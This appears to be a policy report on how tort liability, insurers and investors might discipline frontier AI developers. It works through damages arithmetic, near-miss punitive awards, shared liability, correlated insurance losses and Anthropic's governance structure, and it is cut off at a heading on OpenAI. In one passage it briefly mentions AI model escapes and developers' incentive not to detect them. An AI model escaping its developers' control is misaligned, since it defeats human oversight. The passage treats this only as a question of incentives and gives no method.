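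Suppose that under a negligence rule, courts accept these safeguards as reasonable care, so a company that has them owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Buying them then removes the entire 0.5% chance of losing everything, which is worth $3.65 billion to the company. That is still much less than the $10 billion they cost, so the company would be better off financially being knowingly negligent.

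Both figures hold only if victims always prove their case. If there is a 50% chance that nobody establishes liability, perhaps because investigators can't trace the attack to a model, the company's savings fall by half.

| Who benefits | Yearly value of the safeguards if liability is certain | Yearly value if liability is established half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society | $20 billion | $20 billion |
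| The company, under strict liability | $2.92 billion | $1.46 billion |
| The company, under negligence | $3.65 billion | $1.83 billion |

Even if the company were certain to be held liable, it would have to be worth $2.5 trillion under strict liability, or $2 trillion under negligence, for the safeguards to pay for themselves. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, passed $3 trillion in market value in September 2025. The threat of damages should therefore deter a developer owned by a giant company more than it deters an independent one, if courts can reach the parent's assets.

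The calculation covers only liability. The people who run the company presumably don't want to cause a disaster, and they might lose their own money, reputation or lives in it. But $730 billion is probably more than victims could collect, since the company's shares would collapse after the disaster. Even if victims received all of it, they would get less than 15 cents for each dollar of harm.

### Why negligence holds up slightly better

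The negligence rule gives the company in the example an extra $0.73 billion of incentive, because a careful company is safe from liability under negligence but still has a 0.1% chance of losing everything under strict liability. Ramakrishnan adds that this helps the cautious people inside a developer. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the best safety practices offers some protection against bankruptcy.

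But the benefit is limited, as Ramakrishnan's own example shows. In it, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. On these figures, the incentive from negligence liability is large enough only for the advanced programme, though Ramakrishnan writes that it gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better two.

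With the basic programme, the developer spends $10 million and has an expected loss of $50 million (1% of its assets), for a total of $60 million. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can end its liability for $50 million and save $10 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, ending its liability would cost $200 million, so it would do better to stay with the basic one. Insisting on the comprehensive programme could therefore lead to less care than accepting the advanced one, even though the comprehensive programme would prevent $1.8 billion more expected harm than the basic one.

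Some economists doubt that negligence has this advantage. Shavell's 1986 model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as most AI safeguards do, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* also disputes the usual view, finding that negligence can be better than strict liability, worse or no different, depending on the circumstances. The type of cost matters partly because a company can't lose money in a lawsuit if it has already spent that money on safeguards, so a company that might be ruined gets them at a small discount. When the chance of ruin is 0.5% a year, the discount is only about 0.5%, which barely changes the example above.

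In exchange for this small gain, negligence leaves the remaining risk with the public. After the company in the first example buys its safeguards, its models still cause an average of $5 billion of harm a year (a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion), and the company pays for none of that harm. If the models bring in only $3 billion of benefits a year after the cost of the safeguards, society would be better off without them, but the company has no financial reason to withdraw them. This is the standard objection to negligence, and Shavell says it matters more the larger the expected harm from the activity. Strict liability would solve the problem if the company could pay for the full harm. But it has only $730 billion to lose, so it would count the remaining risk as a cost of $0.73 billion a year and keep the models on sale.

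Courts also need to know more to apply a negligence rule, because they must decide which safeguards were worth buying. If no judge or jury would think to demand the $10 billion set of safeguards, a developer can omit it and still count as careful.

### After a catastrophe

A company would pay no damages, under any liability rule, if an engineered pandemic killed most of the claimants or a war destroyed the legal system. A self-interested company would therefore ignore such outcomes when deciding how much to spend on limiting its liability, even though these are the harms people most want to prevent. If a quarter of the risk in the first example were of this kind, the safeguards' value to society would stay the same, but the company's savings from them would fall by a quarter.

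Governments can also limit liability when the courts still function after a disaster. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, President Bush signed a law that capped the airlines' liability at the limits of their insurance coverage and set up a public fund to compensate victims. Congress might do the same for a frontier AI developer if it considered the company vital to the economy or national security. A developer that expected this protection would have even less reason to fear lawsuits.

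Liability can make a company more reckless after an initial disaster. Suppose the $730 billion developer has already caused the $5 trillion harm and is waiting for a trial it expects to lose. If it behaves cautiously, its shareholders will end up with nothing. If it rushes out a much more powerful model, there may be a small chance that it earns enough to pay the damages and survive, and any further harm will cost it nothing because the damages already exceed what it is worth. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection and worries that a developer in financial distress would race even faster to build superhuman AI. He thinks a negligence rule might reduce the temptation somewhat, because the company would have a better chance of winning the first case and wouldn't want the jury to hear about new recklessness. But trials take years, and the distressed company would still control a frontier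 model during that time.

### The effect on testing and disclosure

Lawyers know from toxic chemical cases that companies may avoid tests whose results claimants could use in court. Ramakrishnan argues that the problem is more serious for frontier AI. In other dangerous industries, regulators counter the incentive to avoid testing. For example, the US government can require companies to test chemicals and to recall unsafe cars. Frontier developers face no such regulation under the baseline, though California's SB 53 now partly counters the incentive by requiring large developers to report serious incidents.

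Fear of lawsuits can also affect how a developer releases a model. If people use the model through the developer's servers, the logs may show what an attacker did with it. If the developer publishes the weights, victims will often be unable to prove which model the attacker ran. The developer therefore has a legal reason to publish the weights, even though it then can't monitor how the model is used or reverse the release.

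Strict liability wouldn't solve this. A claimant wouldn't need evidence that the developer was careless, but would still need evidence that its model caused the harm, and the developer would have even more reason to avoid creating that evidence. Strict liability would also remove a check that exists under negligence, the risk that a jury will find publishing the weights careless in itself. Evidence of carelessness would still matter, because it can lead to punitive damages.

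Ramakrishnan does not measure how much information AI developers withhold for this reason, and developers do sometimes publish unflattering information. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests late, but that admission gave nobody grounds to sue. A better test would be whether developers publish findings that future victims could use against them in court.

Legislators could try to correct the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan would also make directors who had hired no evaluators personally liable after a catastrophe. The prospect of personal ruin might deter directors even when extra damages would make no difference to a company that is already bankrupt. Shavell similarly argues that prison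 can deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter. Ordinary criminal law is already part of the baseline, although prosecutors would usually have to prove at least recklessness to convict an executive of manslaughter.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of his suggestions would fully counteract developers' incentive not to investigate risks. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that these capabilities were emerging, and that developers needed a legal duty to investigate their risks, with independent parties able to check that they did.

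### Punitive damages for near misses

The other proposed fixes try to make developers pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt them. They all need new legislation or a court willing to go well beyond existing law, so they are not part of the baseline.

Gabriel Weil, who advocates strict liability, proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the catastrophe in advance, in instalments it can afford. Suppose near misses are 20 times as common as the $5 trillion disaster, so that the $730 billion company has a 10% chance of a near miss each year. A court could charge it a twentieth of $5 trillion, or $250 billion, for each near miss. If the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a near miss from 10% to 2%, they save the company 8% of $250 billion, or $20 billion. This equals what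 the safeguards are worth to society, and the company would buy them.

Of the repairs discussed here, this is the only one that could deter harms so large that no court would survive them. But it works only if near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. A model might help to design a pandemic virus without any smaller incident first. And a safeguard that prevented only the worst outcomes would not reduce the damages a company paid, because the company would have just as many near misses as before. A court would also have to decide that there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe, rather than 2 or 2,000, with no past catastrophes to count.

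The proposal would also worsen the disclosure problem. If a single reported escape could cost a developer $250 billion, developers would have a strong incentive to avoid detecting escapes.

American courts would be reluctant to go this far on their own. They generally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and many near misses would involve neither. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $100 million of actual damage, a $250 billion award would be 2,500 times as large. In 1993, though, the Court had upheld a $10 million award in a case with $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's proposal could build on that case, but most of it would probably need a statute.

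### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay all the damages for a harm it caused, the other frontier developers should jointly pay the rest. He models this on the state funds that collect money from insurance companies when one of them fails. Safer developers would pay a smaller share.

The main attraction of shared liability is that it would give rivals a reason to police each other. Suppose the other developers could pay another $3 trillion between them. Their expected bill would be $15 billion a year (0.5% of $3 trillion) before the $730 billion company buys its safeguards and $3 billion (0.1%) afterwards, a saving of $12 billion. The company itself would save $2.92 billion under strict liability. Together, these savings exceed the $10 billion cost of the safeguards, so the developers could all gain by agreeing to share that cost. The American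 nuclear industry's shared accident costs and mutual inspections offer some support for this, though the industry shares costs only because Congress required it.

Friedman recognises that his scheme depends on the underlying law. If victims established liability only half the time, the combined saving would fall to $7.46 billion, and the developers would no longer find the safeguards worth buying. The developers would also need to know how dangerous a rival's unreleased models were, and competitors guard that information closely. American courts might find it hard to collect from a Chinese developer.

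The formula he suggests for measuring risk is also a weakness. It is based on computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI products. These reflect a developer's size but give little indication of how careful it is, so a large company with excellent safeguards might pay more than a small one with none.

A company might also take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has lost everything, so that company would have at least as much to lose as it does now. He also considers exceptions for a company that is too valuable to fail, perhaps because it is close to a breakthrough in safety. Such exceptions would be risky, since almost any frontier developer could describe its own research that way.

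### Compulsory insurance

A company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. At a fair price, insuring against the full $5 trillion harm would cost the company in the example $25 billion a year. About 85% of that would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear, so the company would rather not buy the insurance.

The government could require the company to buy the insurance. If the insurer could see whether the company had the safeguards, buying them would cut the premium from $25 billion a year to $5 billion, and the company would save the full $20 billion. The company would also have to consider whether its models were worth developing at all, because even with the safeguards it would pay $5 billion a year for the remaining risk.

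Compulsory insurance would do harm if the insurer couldn't see the company's safeguards, because the company would pay the same premium whether it was careful or not, and its own $730 billion would no longer be at risk. Shavell's 1986 model predicts that a fully insured company would then take no care at all. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) also finds that requiring insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. Insurers could observe some of a frontier AI developer's care, but not all of it. An inspector could confirm that a developer screens requests for help with biological weapons, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff had interpreted an ambiguous test result honestly.

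Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes companies that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. But Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, show that banning parties who can't pay may be the best policy when those parties control the size of a harm but not its likelihood. A developer influences both, for instance by preparing to shut a model down quickly. No frontier developer could meet a requirement to hold $5 trillion, however, so it would amount to a ban on frontier AI.

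A more realistic law might require $10 billion of insurance. This would guarantee some money for victims and give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer. But the safeguards would reduce the fair premium by only 0.4% of $10 billion, or $40 million a year, far less than the $10 billion they cost.

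## Insurers

Most large companies buy liability insurance even where no law requires it, because it pays their legal costs and damages if someone sues them. The insurer can lose money whenever its client is careless, so it has a reason to supervise the client and can start before anyone gets hurt.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders drugs for hospital pharmacies, and it wants $20 million of cover. The insurer's staff study how the company tests the agent and what the agent can do without a person's approval. If they put the chance of a claim for the full amount at 2% a year, the insurer's expected payout is $400,000 a year, and it will charge somewhat more than that. Requiring a pharmacist to approve unusual orders might cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected payout to $100,000, so the insurer could offer the company a discount of up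 to $300,000 for adopting that rule.

The insurer can also make the rule a condition of cover, inspect the company during the year, or refuse to insure it at all. Most policies include a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the client pays itself, so the client still has a reason to avoid losses. The insurer can refuse to pay claims from a client that broke the terms. It can also draw on the experience of all its clients to learn which precautions work, which no single client could do.

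*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at collecting and using the information that good standards require. A shorter version for the Cato Institute adds that regulators' pay does not depend on their results. History offers some support. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, which still drafts many of the model safety codes that American states and cities adopt. Car insurers have funded crash tests for decades, and the results have influenced how manufacturers design cars, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

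The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that such hopes are over-optimistic. They point to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose an uninsured company would have a 1% chance of causing an accident. With insurance and no supervision, it gets careless and the chance rises to 3%. The insurer's conditions then bring it down to 2%. The insurer can truthfully claim to have prevented accidents, but the public would have been safer if the company had never bought the policy. Abraham and Schwarcz think most of what insurers do is reduce carelessness that insurance itself caused.

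In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts that both outcomes happen and asks when each is likely. Insurance has the most room to improve safety where companies were already taking too little care, for instance because they were racing for market share or their founders were overconfident. Trout finds both problems among frontier developers, especially in how they handle catastrophic risks. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in this finding, but also concludes that the benefits will probably not appear unless governments intervene.

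Cyber insurance is the closest test so far, because it also covers a fast-changing technology that criminals exploit. CSIS says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but it also cites a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

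After ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. But they often accepted the client's statement that it was in place without checking. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy because the manufacturer had said it used this protection on its servers when it did not. Travelers found this out only after a ransomware attack. Cyber insurers seem able to raise their minimum standards after they lose money, but they have a poor record of checking whether clients meet them.

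### Four conditions for insurance to work

An insurer can supervise a developer in this way only if the developer faces liability worth insuring against. The insurer also needs data on past losses, losses that are mostly independent of each other, and enough capital to pay claims.

Frontier developers face liability, and the lawsuits against them have alarmed insurers. But an insurer sets premiums based only on the claims it expects to pay, so the gaps in liability weaken insurance too. For example, if victims can never prove which model an attacker used, the insurer has no financial reason to demand safeguards against that attack. The insurer may even gain when a client hides evidence. Trout notes that critics have found insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by concealing information or box-ticking.

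Insurers have little data on AI losses. Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found their answers "informed by views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Pricing cover for frontier developers is even harder, because there are only a few of them, they replace their models every few months, and none has yet caused a catastrophe. Insurers also cannot examine models that a developer releases only to selected customers. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Insurers can still offer cover when data is missing. They insured the first nuclear power plants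 with almost no accident record, but kept the coverage limits low.

Capital is a firmer constraint. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability and property cover, even by combining several policies. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital left after they set aside money for expected claims. They also need that surplus for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. The $5 trillion disaster in the earlier examples would cost more than four times as much as the entire surplus.

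### One $400 million loss and thousands of correlated claims

Losses are correlated when a single cause produces many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Suppose insurers cover 10,000 companies that use AI, each for $10 million, and each company has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. On average 100 companies claim, at a total cost of $1 billion. The insurers charge each company $130,000, which brings in $1.3 billion.

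If the claims are independent, the number in a given year will usually be close to 100, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. A year with 130 claims would be exceptionally bad, but the premiums would still cover it. If another client with an unusually large policy lost $400 million in the same year, the insurers would have to pay that sum from their reserves. They would survive, because it is less than a third of one year's premiums.

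Now suppose all 10,000 companies run the same model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but the insurers pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion, or 77 years of premiums, in the other. If the failure harmed only a fifth of the companies, the 2,000 claims would still cost $20 billion, or about 15 years of premiums.

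Real claims would fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little correlation does a lot of damage. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' claims, the standard deviation becomes

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999ρ)).

When ρ is 0.01, the spread is about 100 claims instead of 10, so insurers would have to prepare for years with 300 claims totaling $3 billion. Signing up more clients would not solve the problem, because the spread would grow as fast as the premiums.

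Insurers normally deal with large shared losses through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer can cover both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because one doesn't cause the other. But companies in Florida and Japan may well use the same AI model. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, add that a hurricane has a measurable strength that helps insurers estimate the damage, whereas a faulty model has no obvious equivalent. They expect insurers to respond by capping what they pay for the failure of any one AI provider, or by excluding such failures. Either step would protect insurers but leave the largest losses with their clients.

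### Cover for businesses that use AI

Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard generative-AI exclusion to general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, supplies the text, and each insurer decides whether to use it. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved.

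More than 60 insurers applied to state regulators for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients had not checked their policies.

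CSIS describes insurers ceasing to cover AI as "regulating by withdrawal" and warns that many businesses will treat an uninsurable activity as if it were illegal. This is a forecast, since CSIS also says most existing policies still cover AI. A business without cover can keep using AI, and it may take more care because it will bear any losses itself. But it loses an insurer with a reason to inspect its systems and tell it which precautions work.

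A small specialist market instead sells coverage for AI failures. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that pay out if an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations up to $25 million per client. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million for failures of AI agents, such as invented facts or leaked data.

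AIUC comes closest to Ben-Shahar and Logue's idea. It combines insurance with its own safety standard and an audit, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. One founder used to work at Anthropic and another was chief operating officer of METR, so the company knows more about frontier models than most insurers. But it is too new to have a published claims record, and its policies mainly concern how businesses use agents. An auditor can check whether a hospital limits what its agent may order, but the hospital can't tell the auditor how well the developer protects its model weights or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities.

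Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market in May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats, mostly from catalogues that software-security specialists maintain, and compared them with 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged whether public documents showed that the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no position.

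| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear ("silent") | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The 52.7% figure describes insurers' marketing more than the protection they provide. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public description named it, without examining signed contracts or claims paid, and they call the result an upper bound. More than half of the 26 entries were specialist AI products, so a large share of positive answers was almost inevitable. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, shows much less cover because it deals with eight conventional types of corporate insurance. Of its 112 combinations of risk and policy, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 are fully available.

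The specialist products also do not closely match the losses that have occurred. None of the 3,054 public incidents in a companion study involved model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as conditions change, but seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. No product in the main study covered the combined losses from a single model failing at many companies.

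### Cover for the developers themselves

The best evidence on OpenAI's insurance cover is an October 2025 *Financial Times* report, relayed by Insurance Journal (2025). People familiar with the policy said it covered up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person said the figure was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits then in progress. There is no comparable public figure for Anthropic.

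A $300 million policy, like the $10 billion policy in the earlier example, gives an insurer little reason to worry about catastrophes. The insurer would pay more attention to ordinary lawsuits, which are far more likely to reach the limit.

The policy probably wouldn't cover some catastrophes anyway. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer could try to use the infrastructure exclusion to deny a claim in a case like the attack on a town's water. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single error, often to much less than the limit for the whole year.

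With so little cover available, OpenAI considered insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. One option was a captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure its own risks. CSIS says Anthropic also explored a captive, but the *Financial Times* passage quoted in Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* names only OpenAI. Neither company has publicly confirmed setting one up.

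A captive can make it easier to pay claims because it sets money aside in advance. But it does not give the developer an independent supervisor, because the parent company appoints the captive's managers and bears its losses. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the risk might question the developer more closely.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its current insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also said even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to provide it. Companies list every danger they can think of in these documents,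 partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is consistent with what brokers and insurers have said.

The filing also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that cover for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic could afford the settlement without much help. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion every 17 days.

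That weakens an insurer's main threat, which is to refuse cover. A small builder who can't get insurance may have to close, because customers won't hire an uninsured builder. A frontier developer can pay ordinary claims from its own funds, and its customers have few other suppliers. Alphabet and Microsoft could each pay even $20 billion, which Trout considers the most insurance anyone can buy. Insurers probably have more influence over smaller developers, whose customers often ask for proof of insurance before signing a contract.

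### The nuclear model

Proposals for catastrophic AI insurance usually start from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power. Insurers at the time offered at most $60 million of liability cover per reactor. This was a large sum for a single risk, but a serious accident could have cost far more, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability. From 1975 it began to replace the government's share with money from reactor operators, and compensation now comes in three stages.

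1. The operator buys private liability insurance, currently $500 million for each site, from a pool of insurers that share the risk.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. The operators owe nothing beyond that. The act commits Congress to consider what further compensation victims should get, but it does not guarantee any amount.

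This arrangement solves, for nuclear power, several problems that frontier AI has. The shared contributions raise far more money than insurers would commit to one reactor. Operators have to give up many of their usual legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Because operators share the cost of an accident, they have a reason to support INPO's inspections of each other's plants.

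Government helped create this system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission will not license a large reactor unless its operator has the insurance and has agreed to the shared contributions, so no operator can stay out and leave the others to pay. The commission also sets safety standards, inspects plants and can shut them down. The insurance pool sends its own engineers to inspect reactors, but it has never had to decide by itself whether a reactor is safe enough to run. Insurers have also needed government support to cover other risks that could overwhelm them. Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance scheme in 1993 after IRA bombings in London, and the United States followed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks.

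Even with a statute and a regulator, the cover is limited. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and no American accident has required the shared contributions. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. A similar accident in the United States would cost several times the $16 billion available.

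Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS takes the proposal seriously but doubts that the nuclear rules would transfer easily. There are only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses around the world. This objection applies less to catastrophes that a developer causes directly than to losses among businesses that use AI, because there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor operators. But the model behind an attack is harder to identify than a leaking reactor.

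Trout favours a narrow requirement that the leading developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would buy this cover from one specialised insurer that they jointly owned, and the law would stop them from using their own captive insurers instead. Such an insurer could afford expert inspectors, and developers could not escape its conditions by switching to a more lenient competitor. Trout does not expect developers to create it without a legal mandate.

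## Investors and owners

An insurer earns the same premium however well its client does, so it mainly worries about losses. Shareholders also profit when a risky product succeeds, and as owners they may be able to decide which risks the company takes. They can influence a frontier developer by providing or withholding capital, voting, choosing directors, putting proposals to a shareholder vote, or suing over misleading statements.

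### Who holds power at five developers

Investors who relied on a false statement when they bought shares may be able to sue any of the five companies in the table. The other powers mostly belong to a few people.

| Developer | Main sources of capital | Who controls the votes | Who chooses the directors | Shareholder proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public investors, Google, Amazon, chip suppliers | Seven founders, with 50.1% | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders normally decide the rest | Possible, but the founders can defeat them |
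| OpenAI | Microsoft and other investors | The OpenAI Foundation, on the choice of directors | The foundation | Only once its shares are listed |
| Alphabet | Its own profits, some borrowing | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half | In effect, Page and Brin | Possible, but the two can defeat them |
| Meta | Its own profits, some borrowing | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | In effect, Zuckerberg | Possible, but he can defeat them |
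| xAI | Its parent company, SpaceX | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | In effect, Musk | Only at SpaceX |

Withholding capital is the only way investors can influence a developer without votes, but it is a weak one at present. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering (IPO) of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a private sale to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its contractual commitments for the year from 30 September come to $70.7 billion, so no investor could stop its work soon by refusing it more money. Alphabet and Meta depend on outside capital even less.

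Investors who still owe Anthropic money can attach conditions, but the conditions made public so far mostly reward growth. Google's contract allowed it to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published version. After the private sale, only $10 billion of Google's conditional funding remained, according to Zinner. AMD promised to buy shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. An investor could instead write a contract that released money only after an outside evaluator had approved a model's safeguards.

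### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits.
- Class T is a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.
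- Class N earns the same profits as Class A but has no vote unless the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold this class, and Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company.
- Class E gives employees a vote on a few specified matters.

Public shareholders can therefore own most of the company's profits without controlling any of its decisions. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Their votes matter mainly if most founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, because its votes then divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Anthropic's version is elaborate, but 41% of the companies that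 listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's structure. Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still allowing profits for investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees choose their own successors. In October the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given their backgrounds, though trustees who pick directors may need sound judgement about people more than technical expertise.

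Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so a trustee who thought a model too dangerous could try to stop its release only through the directors. The exception is when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models create the same danger anyway. In that case, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report. Sharma (2026) describes this rule in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* and asks how the company would settle a disagreement between the two.

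The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. Its appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. One of them resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. For about five months, then, the trust was entitled to a majority but had appointed only three of the six directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

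Outsiders would find it hard to make the trustees do their job. Sharma explains that shareholders suing to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and throughout the case. At the offer price, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Insulation from pressure in both directions

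Anthropic's governance structure lets its founders ignore investors who want the company to move faster or more cautiously. For example, they could ignore a hedge fund that bought $5 billion of stock and demanded the next model three months early, or a pension fund that spent the same amount and demanded three more months of testing.

Whether this insulation helps safety depends on what investors would otherwise have pushed for. Shareholders in fast-growing technology companies have more often pressed for growth than for delay, so it probably helps somewhat, but it also leaves the result to the founders' judgement. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would keep control afterwards. That reduces their personal gain from recklessness, but it would also leave them in charge of a company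 in which they had much less money at stake.

The structure does not reduce pressure from suppliers and competitors. If Anthropic's $70.7 billion of commitments falls due evenly over the year, it would owe more than $17 billion during a 90-day delay, whatever it earned. Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of such a delay before approving a launch, so they know whether they can afford to stop. Anthropic can afford one delay of that length. But Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, and it can meet those only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

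### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

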